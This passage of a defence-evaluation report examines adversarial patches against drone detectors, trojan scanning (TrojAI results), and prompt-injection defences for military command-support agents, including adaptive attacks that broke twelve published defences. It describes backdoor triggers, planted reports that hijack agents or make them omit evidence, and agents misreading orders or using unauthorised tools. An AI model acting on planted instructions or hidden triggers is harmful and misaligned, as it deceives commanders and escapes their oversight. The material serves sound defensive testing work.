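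An enemy can deliberately cause false alarms by setting out printed sheets that trigger the detector but hide nothing. Suppose such sheets appear in 1% of frames and trigger an alarm 99% of the time. They add 9,900 alarms per million frames, and only one alarm in 200 now points to a hidden vehicle. Reducing ordinary false alarms doesn't solve this, because the sheets look just like real patches. Even a detector with an ordinary false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be back to about one useful alarm in 100.

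### Cross-checks between sensors

A printed sheet changes a car's colours but not the heat of its engine, so a thermal camera may still find a car that an ordinary camera misses. A system can compare the two cameras' results and treat a disagreement as a sign of tampering. It then switches to a fallback mode, such as looking again from another angle, handing the decision to an analyst or holding fire.

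Disagreements also occur without tampering. If the ordinary camera finds 90% of vehicles and the thermal camera finds 70%, with unrelated errors, they would disagree about 34% of vehicles. If a patch cuts the ordinary camera's detection rate to 20%, they would disagree about 62% of patched vehicles. An alarm based on disagreement would therefore miss 38% of the patched vehicles and go off for 34% of the others.

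The second sensor may be more useful for finding vehicles than for raising alarms. A system that reports every vehicle that either camera finds catches 97% of unpatched vehicles and 76% of patched ones, compared with 20% for the ordinary camera alone. It also reports both cameras' false detections, so a team has to count those before deciding whether to use it.

These invented figures assume that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. An enemy will look for something that defeats both, such as a cover that hides a vehicle's colours and its heat. Thick smoke or fog may also degrade both pictures at once. A team should measure how often both sensors miss the same vehicle under each covering in the threat model, rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

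The fallback mode needs testing too. Handing over to an analyst fails if the enemy has jammed the link. If the drone flies home whenever its sensors disagree, the enemy can end the mission with a cheap printed sheet that makes them disagree. A false alarm does much less harm if the drone only takes a second look from another angle, which uses some time and fuel, so more drastic responses need stronger evidence of tampering.

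### Scanning a model for hidden triggers

Input checks look for tampering during use, but an attacker may have tampered with the model itself long before. A backdoored, or trojaned, model behaves normally until a trigger appears. IARPA's *TrojAI SlickSheet* (2024) gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. A planted trigger such as, perhaps, a particular badge could make the model misclassify anyone who wears it. Ordinary tests won't reveal this, because the test pictures don't contain the badge.

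Demand for ways to check finished models is likely to grow. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two US House committees call American companies' adoption of Chinese models with downloadable weights a security risk. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A buyer who can't inspect how a supplier trained a model would naturally want to scan it.

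The best evidence on such scans comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers, for tasks that ranged from recognising traffic signs to filtering malware. In some object detectors, a patch on one animal or vehicle made only that object disappear from the output. For each challenge, research teams received sample models and submitted scanning software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on models the teams had not seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

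Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, and works best on smaller models when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. For each possible wrong answer $t$, a simple version looks for the pattern $m$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x\oplus m),\,t)\big]+\lambda\,|m|,$$

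where $x\oplus m$ is an input with the pattern added and $|m|$ is the pattern's size. If a small pattern turns almost every input into the same wrong answer, someone may have planted it.

The table gives the best trigger-inversion scores on several challenges. The last row covers all the scanners submitted. The score, AUC, is the probability that a scanner rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

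| Type of model | Challenge | Models in hidden test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Android malware filters | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic filters | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models, pretrained | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Language models, instruction-tuned | October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

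Many of these scores are good, but most come from scanners that the teams had tuned to the type of model being tested. To see how well the scanners transferred, the testers ran those from each of three challenges on the other two. All three challenges involved image classifiers, so this was a fairly small change. One team's scanner did well on its own challenge and poorly on both others. Another team's later versions did well on two of the three and reasonably on the third. The testers couldn't run a scanner on just any other task, because each was specialised for one kind of data. Adapting to a new domain took the teams significant work.

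NIST therefore warns that its leaderboard results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". An encouraging exception was BAIT, a scanner for language models, which got a perfect score on a revised NIST challenge at the first attempt, without tuning. But the challenge was small, and every scanner failed on the instruction-tuned models that followed.

An attacker can also plant a less reliable trigger. One that works half the time could still help an enemy with many trucks to hide. Reese and colleagues tested scanners on models whose triggers worked only some of the time. On models that answer questions about a text, the scanners typically lost less than 0.05 AUC. On pretrained language models, four scanners scored perfectly on the original triggers, but the worst of the four did no better than guessing on 12 models with weaker triggers.

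In most of the challenges that the testers analysed, between 4% and 14% of clean models were also wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best scanners. Trigger inversion partly explains this, because it resembles the search for an adversarial patch, and a clean model can be vulnerable to patches that nobody planted. In several challenges, the wrongly flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. Hardening a model against attack may therefore make it more likely to fail a scan for triggers.

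How far a scanner's flags can be trusted also depends on how common poisoned models are. About half of TrojAI's models contained triggers. If a scanner catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine in ten of the models it flags in such a collection would be poisoned. If only one supplier's model in 1,000 contains a trigger, fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be poisoned. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would turn away a tenth of honest suppliers.

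A model flagged for tampering is also hard to repair. Reese and colleagues report methods that weaken a trigger, but say that removing one completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because a trigger could be a topic or the course of a conversation. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters (learned numbers), and leading open-weight models are many times larger. A clean scan therefore can't settle the House chairs' concern about these larger models.

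### When a detector earns a place

A tamper detector or scanner can still be useful as one of several layers of defence, provided its developers have let someone try to beat it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which studies defences for language models, draws the same conclusion from the earlier failures and adds that the attacker must be free to change strategy in response. For the drone, this means testers must attack the vehicle detector and the tamper detector together, using patches that have been shown to hide trucks when the tamper detector is off. If the defence involves randomness, Talluri recommends at least 50 draws.

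A team has to measure the false alarm rate on mission footage that includes the unusual but harmless objects soldiers and civilians leave lying about. It should report the rate in alarms per hour and compare it with the time operators have to respond. It also needs to decide what happens after an alarm, and test that response against an enemy who triggers alarms on purpose. To measure false alarms from a model scanner, the team should run it on clean models with the same design and training as the model being offered, including hardened versions.

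A new detection layer should catch attacks that the existing ones miss. If two checks each miss 20% of attacks, together they miss 4% when their errors are unrelated, but 20% when both miss the same ones. In TrojAI, different scanners often made similar judgements, with an average correlation between their scores above 0.6 in each challenge examined. Two ways of combining scanners performed well on the models used to build the combination, but their error scores changed by an average of 51% and 60% on fresh models, compared with 14% for the best single scanners. Another analysis in the same programme did find a benefit from combining scanners from different teams. Testers can only find out whether a new layer adds protection by running all the layers together against the same attacks.

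Finally, the system has to remain acceptable if the detector fails. A team can reasonably use a detector to choose which frames an analyst reviews first or which supplier's model needs a closer look. It should not remove another safeguard, such as a human check before a strike, just because the detector has raised no alarm.

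## Do defences for language models and agents hold in command support?

In 2025, attackers who adapted their methods to twelve published defences for language models got past all of them, much as earlier attackers had with defences for image models. Several newer defences have done better, especially those that limit what a model can do. But the main tests used office, banking and travel tasks, and these defences do not stop a model from repeating a convincing lie.

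The question became pressing in June 2026, when the Department of War (the Pentagon) launched its Agent Network programme. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps, such as searching a database or sending a message. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, these agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets on their own, and the department promises rigorous testing throughout development and fielding. Its AI website gives the programme's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

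Other Pentagon offices are building agents too. An intelligence security official outside the programme said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (Defense One, *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

### How a document can mislead a model

Suppose an officer asks for a summary of 40 reports on a river crossing, and the enemy wrote one of them. That report might contain a false claim, such as that a bridge is too weak to carry tanks, and the model may repeat it. Or it might contain text that the model treats as an instruction, so that it leaves out other reports or sends a file to the wrong person. Researchers call this second attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model through a document instead of through the user.

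Injection is possible because the model receives the officer's request and the reports as one stream of text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare it to SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database run text from a web form as a command. Programmers dealt with that by setting the command's structure before adding the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates orders from information, so engineers can't apply the same fix inside the model.

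Text reaches a language model intact, whereas a printed patch has to work at different distances and in different lighting. It is also hard to set a limit on text changes like the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a report. A successful attack on an agent may make it take an action that nobody requested, while an attack on a vehicle detector makes it miss a truck.

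### Where the defences intervene

Some developers train the model to rank instructions by source. The operator's standing rules outrank the user's request, and both outrank anything in a retrieved document. Training makes the model tend to follow this ranking but does not guarantee that it will. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks, not adapted to this defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success.

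Filters are separate programs that screen what a model reads or writes and block anything that looks hostile. Other defences try to keep untrusted text apart from the request by marking where that text begins and ends or by repeating the request after it.

Limits on tools don't depend on recognising hostile text. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database search or an email program. Progent, one such defence, checks every call against a set of rules, so an agent writing a summary can't send email, whatever the documents contain. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and can block an action that depends on an untrusted source. With human approval, a person must agree before an important action goes ahead.

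Limits on an agent's tools can't prevent it from writing a misleading summary, because writing summaries is what it is supposed to do. Narisetty and colleagues list this among the gaps that would remain even if the limits worked perfectly. It is serious for an intelligence staff, whose main product is text that other people act on.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, reports attacks on twelve defences. The researchers used automated searches and also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to produce forbidden content.

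| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, up to 95% for MELON |

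For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. For Meta-SecAlign, it was 2% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker controls. Meta-SecAlign would therefore have met a guideline that required a rate below 5% on AgentDojo, although an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time in the same setting.

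The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and tested whether each defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take. This assumption seems right for a defence ministry, since a hostile intelligence service has the resources for a few days of computing.

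Human attackers were better than the automated ones. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. An automated test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but combining several did not solve the problem.

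### What has held up better since

Defensive training has improved. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecOPD* that earlier methods failed partly because they graded each answer as a whole, so the model could not learn which words had gone wrong. In their method, the model answers a request that includes planted text. The original model is then given the same request without the planted text and scores each word or part of a word in that answer. An automated adaptive attack called PISmith succeeded 9.0% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Two of the four researchers also worked on Meta-SecAlign.

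*SecPO* (2026) applies adversarial training to planted text. The most successful of three adaptive attacks against it worked 13.3% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to judge whether each instruction it finds in a document is relevant to the user's task. All six adaptive attacks against it succeeded less than 10% of the time. Judging relevance may be less suited to intelligence work, where a competent enemy would make a planted report highly relevant to the task.

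Low figures like these are also evidence of robustness only if the attack works properly. *RAISED* (2026) tested its own defence against the PISmith attack. In most configurations the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper does not count this as robustness and calls the question open, but a less scrupulous supplier could have reported a success rate of zero.

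*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, testing ten defences on five models. Its automated attacker receives feedback only on whether each attempt worked, and has just six rounds to improve. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
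| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which also limits actions. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. ROPE, which tracks the source of information, did well too, but largely the same researchers developed both ROPE and the benchmark.

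The defences made the agents less useful. Agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with PIGuard and ProtectAI, which removed harmless text that the agents needed. DRIFT reduced task completion by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini, and Progent reduced it by at most 7 points on any model. CaMeL caused the largest reduction on four of the five models. Its developers had reported a much smaller one, with the defended agent solving 77% of tasks under attack compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Measurements of how much a defence reduces usefulness may therefore transfer no better than measurements of how well it protects.

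The break-even calculation used for patches also applies here. If a hijacked task is as bad as an unfinished one, DRIFT is worth using on GPT-4o-mini once about 28% of tasks involve planted text. The threshold for Progent is at most 14%. If a hijacking is five times as bad, the thresholds fall to 7% and 3%. A headquarters would probably consider a hijacking far more than five times as bad, which favours limits on tools even when attacks are rare.

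Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller test of Progent with a weaker open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack, and the researchers acknowledge this possibility. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Progent also had greater drawbacks in this test, as the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

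How fully a request specifies the task affects how well a defence works. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify the action and its details from those that leave some or all of this to a document. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of fully specified tasks, but on 54.2% of those in which the document determined what to do. A filter flags text that resembles an instruction, but when the agent is already searching for things to do, planted text can pass as ordinary information. "List the bridges in these reports" is therefore a safer request than "deal with whatever these reports call for". An agent that continuously scans intelligence feeds for developments has a task closer to the second request.

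### What changes in a headquarters

The enemy can repeatedly plant reports where it expects an intelligence service to look. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate with a hundred attempts would have been about 99%, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Even so, the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an enemy who can plant a hundred reports.

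A more skilful enemy may plant false evidence instead of instructions. It could plant a false report, set up a decoy for a drone to photograph, and send a radio message for the other side to intercept, giving the model three sources that agree. The summary would then be wrong even if every defence against injection worked perfectly. The same deception can fool human analysts, so a fair test would compare the model with analysts who read the same reports.

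The Department of War provides commercial models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to all its personnel through GenAI.mil, on networks for sensitive and classified information. A company that runs a public service can look for new attacks across all its users and update its filters. The company probably can't see the traffic on a classified network, so the armed forces have to monitor for attacks themselves and arrange for updates to reach the network.

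Civilian safeguards may also block legitimate military work. RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop a model from giving its own user dangerous information, but a bomb disposal officer may need to know how a device works. If a supplier retrains the model to answer such questions, its resistance to planted text may also change, so testers need to measure it again. Military documents are also full of genuine orders, which filters may mistake for planted instructions. A filter that blocks a quarter of the useful text in an office might block more in a headquarters, though none of these studies tested one there.

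Long chains of actions give small errors more chances to do harm. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. In an agent, errors usually aren't independent, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. An agent with a lasting memory may also read a planted report and use it in a plan days later. A test that starts every task with an empty memory can't detect this.

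### Why the tested agent may differ from the fielded one

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how well existing test methods suit such agents. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind these practices, in four groups. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

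| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can set out the behaviour, inputs and connected systems in advance | Agents choose sources and tools while running, and new tools may be added |
| Stability | Trials are repeatable, evidence stays current and the objective stays fixed | Variation builds up over many steps, memory accumulates and priorities shift |
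| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text, which each one interprets |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents work faster than staff can check |

One illustration is an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea across changes of watch. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. The agent now behaves differently than it did when it passed the test, but nobody has changed the software, so nothing triggers a retest.

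Another agent reorders priorities as a campaign develops. It might do so because of new intelligence or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the final list of priorities could look the same either way. A test that checks only that list would miss the difference.

A defence that works on each agent in a network may also fail on the network as a whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone. An attacker who used them together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

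In assurance-case terms, Richard and colleagues place the weakness in the argument linking the evidence to the claim. A contractor could honestly complete every required test of an Agent Network tool and still have little basis for predicting what the tool will do after a month in a headquarters. They cite the Agent Network programme as an example of why the problem is urgent, but they did not test it.

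Their conclusions come from public documents and interviews with about a dozen experts, found through personal contacts, rather than from trials. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The argument is persuasive for agents with memory and a changing set of tools, but it applies much less to a model that summarises one document and then starts afresh.

### Claims that tests can still support

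Richard and colleagues think narrower claims remain possible if the supporting methods mature. One approach is to limit the agent's role. "This agent summarises reports on river crossings for a brigade staff" is far easier to test than "this agent supports planning". Civilian developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they define an operational design domain, although weather and road types are easier to list than the things an enemy might do.

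Rules that software enforces while the agent runs can support a stronger claim. For example, a team can check that an agent cannot send a file outside the headquarters, whatever it reads. Progent and similar defences suit this approach well. The claim is limited to the behaviour the rule controls, so it doesn't establish that the agent's advice is sound.

Testers can also judge the whole sequence of steps instead of the final answer. An agent might produce a good plan after consulting a database it had no permission to use. Checking thousands of sequences by hand is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues report that no judge in the first expert-checked benchmark did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend using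 such judges to select cases for closer review, not to certify a system.

Testers can run the same task many times and report how much the results vary. If the rate of successful attacks varies by 3 percentage points between identical runs, a drop from 6% to 4% may not be due to the defence. Some evidence will have to come from monitoring the system in service, and that evidence will need an expiry date.

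Richard and colleagues don't examine whether people can supervise these systems, because that requires studies of human operators. This omission matters for Agent Network, whose main safeguard is that commanders make every decision. A commander who chooses among three options may never learn of a fourth that the agent dropped because of a planted report. Commanders who get frequent requests for approval can also start to approve them out of habit. Richard and colleagues suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. If operators almost never reject one, either the agent is very good or they aren't checking. Testers could find out which by inserting some bad recommendations during an exercise.

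### Testing whether an agent understands its orders

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test aimed directly at command support. Before deployment, military operators write realistic orders and record exactly what each one means. A red team then prepares misleading surroundings for each order, such as false intelligence or faked sensor data. The agent receives the orders in both normal and manipulated settings, and evaluators compare its interpretation with the recorded meaning. The score for $N$ orders is

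$$\mathrm{IAS}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d\big(I_i^{\mathrm{intended}},\,I_i^{\mathrm{actual}}\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the intended and actual meanings, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. The procurement agency sets the minimum score.

Writing down the meaning in advance is the best part of the proposal, because it stops evaluators from deciding afterwards that whatever the agent did was reasonable. Using manipulated settings also tests the agent against enemy interference, which an ordinary instruction-following test would leave out.

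The score is much weaker. It is an average, so an agent that understands 99 orders perfectly but reads "abort" as "continue" in the hundredth gets 0.99. Sahoo also acknowledges that the distance $d$ is undefined. Software that compares wording might treat "hold fire until the bridge is clear" and "open fire when the bridge is clear" as close, although a unit that confused them could kill people. Military judges would do better, but they would have to agree on how much worse one misunderstanding is than another.

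The test may also miss deception about facts. In Sahoo's hypothetical example, an enemy feeds false sensor data to a group of surveillance drones, and three of them accept that a valuable target is present. The interpretation score falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the drones still interpret their orders correctly. A separate measure of how far the drones' assessments differ from the operator's detects the problem, but it helps only if the operator has not been deceived as well.

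Nobody has yet calibrated these scores on a real system, so a minimum of 0.9 would have no established meaning. The test is more useful for comparing the same agent with and without a defence. Suppose a filter raises the share of orders that the agent understands in manipulated settings from 70% to 80%, but lowers it in normal settings from 96% to 90%. The filter would improve the overall result only if more than about 38% of orders arrived in manipulated settings. Testers should also report abort and ceasefire orders separately, because a filter that blocked even a few of them could be unacceptable however well it handled the rest.

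## How should a defence organisation test whether a technique transfers?

The scores proposed for command agents were most useful for comparing one agent with and without a defence. A test of transfer repeats that comparison under conditions that get steadily closer to combat. The steps below run roughly from least to most expensive, so the organisation can reject a technique that fails on stored pictures before it takes up a week on a test range.

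| Step | What the team does | What a good result helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Writes down the expected benefit, the operational design domain (ODD) and the threat model | That supplier and user mean different things by "robust" |
| 2. Reproduce | Reruns the published test with the published code | That a later failure comes from faulty installation |
| 3. Compare | Runs the hardened and plain models on the same pictures from its own sensor | That the benefit depends on the benchmark's pictures |
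| 4. Attack | Searches for the worst change the enemy could physically make, separately for each model | That the technique only stops attacks made for something else |
| 5. Use the real hardware | Compresses both models and runs them on the onboard computer | That compression or delay removes the benefit |
| 6. Go outdoors | Lets a red team use real objects against the whole system | That the benefit exists only on screen |
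| 7. Watch the operators | Records what people decide with each version | That the benefit changes nothing people do |
| 8. Retest | Repeats the relevant steps after each change | That the benefit has expired |

Step 4 gives the least certain answer, because someone may later find a better attack.

Much of the free software for steps 2 to 4 comes from Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *GARD* explains that defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and that the usual measures of robustness could be irrelevant to security. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and some of its tools went to the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Those tools include Armory, a testbed for defences, and the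 Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences. Armory's developers have since reworked it into a more flexible library, according to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, took cryptography as the model because its methods improved when outsiders could try to break them (quoted in DARPA, 2021). An armed force can't publish its vehicle detector, but it can prefer published defences that outsiders have been free to attack.

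### A claim that a test can contradict

Published claims often need clarifying before anyone can test them. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) reports that patches fooled common drone detectors up to 84% of the time, and that its defence reduces the attack success rate by about 30% on average. A rate of 84% would fall to 54% if that means 30 percentage points, or to about 59% if it means 30% of the original rate. Because 84% is a maximum and 30% is an average, the tests may not have produced either result.

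A claim for the drone's vehicle detector could be that, in daylight and from 60 to 120 metres above roads, the hardened version finds at least 10 percentage points more of the patched trucks and at most 8 points fewer of the others. The claim should also fix the number of false alarms per hour, because otherwise one version could score better merely by reporting more objects. Armory's *Scenarios* has a format worth copying, which lists the attacker's objectives, resources and operating environment beside the measures of success for each test.

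A team should reproduce the published result before testing the technique on military images, even when time is short. Otherwise, if the technique fails, the team can't tell whether it doesn't transfer or was implemented incorrectly. The team should also reproduce the published attack against the undefended model, because a faulty attack makes any defence look good.

### The same pictures, with and without the defence

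For step 3, the team needs to change only the model. A set of software standards called MAITE makes this easier by defining five interchangeable components: a dataset, a loader that delivers it in batches, a model, a metric, and an "augmentation" that alters the data. A tester can run the plain detector, substitute the hardened one, and rerun the test without rewriting the rest.

The augmentation in a test can be an attack or simulated sensor damage, as NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes. A camera sees an adversarial patch on a truck through haze and its own lens, so the test has to add the patch before simulating haze and lens blur.

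MAITE's automatic checks cover the names and types of the data that components exchange. They might not catch the error when a model built for brightness values from 0 to 1 receives values from 0 to 255. Such a model could pass every check and detect nothing, and a careless team might blame the defence being tested.

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* (2021) reports this kind of comparison for 100 overhead pictures from the xView dataset, giving mean average precision with and without Armory's baseline defence. That defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and is meant to discard the attack with it. On unattacked pictures, the defence lowered mean average precision from 0.284 to 0.232. The last column below gives the result of the break-even calculation used for ARMOR.

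| Attack | Patch width in pixels | Plain, attacked | Defended, attacked | Attacked share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 | never |
| Masked PGD | 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 69% |
| Masked PGD | 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 76% |
| Robust DPatch | 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 | never |
| Robust DPatch | 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 | never |
| Robust DPatch | 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 | never |

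A gap of 0.003 is not meaningful with so few pictures. But the defence lost about 0.05 on clean pictures and never gained half that much under attack, so a team that saw these figures for its own sensor could stop testing the defence.

### An attack made for the defence

The same kind of defence looks far better in the *DoD Tutorial* for HEART, a library that IBM Research built from a selection of ART's tools. HEART is meant for engineers who test AI for the US Department of Defense, and it follows the MAITE standards. In the tutorial, a fictional engineer tests a drone's object detector, and JPEG compression raises the detector's mean average precision under attack from 0.085 to 0.274.

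That demonstrates the software well, but it would be poor evidence that a defence works. Amelia's attack took only one step. The test used five pictures and treated the detector's own confident answers as the truth, which is why the detector scored a perfect 1 without an attack. Most importantly, Amelia computed the attack on the undefended detector, because gradients can't pass back through the compression. HEART acknowledges that attacking the complete, defended model would be ideal.

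If a defence's compression step prevents testers from computing a useful gradient, they can often keep the step when they run the model and ignore it when they compute the gradient, much as they do with rounding in a compressed network. A project team that copied the tutorial without this change would be reporting how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Amelia then tries a patch, reasoning soundly that compression barely affects a strong, local pattern. The patch works, though the tutorial's evidence is a visual check of a single picture. A full test would optimise the patch with the compression in place and score it on many pictures.

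An organisation also needs to test the attackers it uses to evaluate a defence. GARD's outputs include a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, which are small examples of common ideas for building defences. The organisation could have its attackers try to break dummies with known weaknesses before they see the real system. If they can't, their failure to break the supplier's defence is only weak evidence that it is robust.

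Testers can keep an attack within physical limits without printing every pattern. For one Armory dataset, photographers placed green screens in 15 scenes and recorded the lighting. They used three shapes of screen, three distances, three heights and three camera angles, which gave more than 1,000 pictures. Software can then insert any pattern as if it were printed. A defence organisation could photograph trucks once with green sheets on their roofs, then use the pictures to design a new attack for every new defence. In video, the pattern must stay the same in every frame, as Armory's tracking tests require, because a printed sheet can't change as the drone flies past. The method leaves out creases, glare and mud, so the organisation still has to test a few printed sheets outdoors later.

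### When hardening pays

Suppose that steps 3 and 4 give the following invented results. The plain detector finds 92% of trucks without patches and 40% of trucks with them. Hardening changes these figures to 86% and 55%. The gain under attack is therefore 15 points and the loss without an attack is 6, so by detections alone hardening pays when the attacked share of encounters, $p$, satisfies

$$p>\frac{6}{15+6}\approx 29\%.$$

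If the enemy attacks 200 of 1,000 encounters, the plain detector finds 816 trucks and the hardened one finds 798. If it attacks 400, the plain detector finds 712 and the hardened one finds 736.

As with ARMOR, the threshold shifts if some misses matter more than others. An enemy with a limited supply of patches will probably put them on the vehicles it most wants to keep, and those may be the ones a commander most wants to find. Let missing an attacked vehicle be $k$ times as bad as missing an ordinary one. Suppose also that hardening adds $F$ false alarms per 100 encounters, each costing a fraction $c$ of an ordinary miss. Hardening then pays when

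$$15kp>6(1-p)+cF.$$

With $k=3$ and no extra false alarms, the threshold drops from 29% to 12%. With $k=1$ and ten extra false alarms, each a tenth as bad as a miss, it rises to 33%. A commander should choose these weights, rather than an engineer setting them implicitly by picking a metric.

The harder problem is that the enemy chooses $p$, possibly after learning which detector it faces. A patch lowers the plain detector's chance of finding a truck by 52 percentage points, but the hardened detector's by only 31. Patches also take labour and delay the enemy. The table shows what happens if the enemy uses them only when they lower the chance of detection by some minimum amount.

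| Minimum drop that makes a patch worthwhile | Plain detector | Hardened detector | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Enemy uses patches, 40% found | Enemy uses patches, 55% found | Hardened, by 15 points |
| 40 points | Enemy uses patches, 40% found | Enemy doesn't bother, 86% found | Hardened, by 46 points |
| 60 points | Enemy doesn't bother, 92% found | Enemy doesn't bother, 86% found | Plain, by 6 points |

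In the middle row, hardening helps most, but the footage contains no evidence of the benefit. Analysts would see no patches, conclude that $p$ is zero, and recommend going back to the plain detector. The share of attacks observed in service is therefore a poor guide to whether a defence is needed.

An enemy may also save its patches for the night of an offensive. If that night accounts for 5% of the year's encounters, the yearly average is far below 29%, and hardening is worthwhile only if a miss that night is at least 7.6 times as bad as an ordinary one, which it could easily be. Switching to the hardened detector when an offensive seems likely would avoid most of the everyday loss, but it would fail against a surprise attack, which the patches are meant to help achieve.

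### How many trials are enough

The 299 straight successes needed to show a 99% detection rate follow from a general formula. If a system gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate $q$ still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-q)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. A single failure raises it to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

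The limit on the failure rate applies only to the conditions the team tested. If all 300 trials took place in dry daylight, they set no limit for dusk. If the team spreads them evenly over six conditions and sees no failures, the 50 trials in each condition limit its failure rate only to about 6%. Teams tend to quote the lower limit from the whole set alongside the full ODD it was supposed to cover, even though the trials don't establish that limit for each condition.

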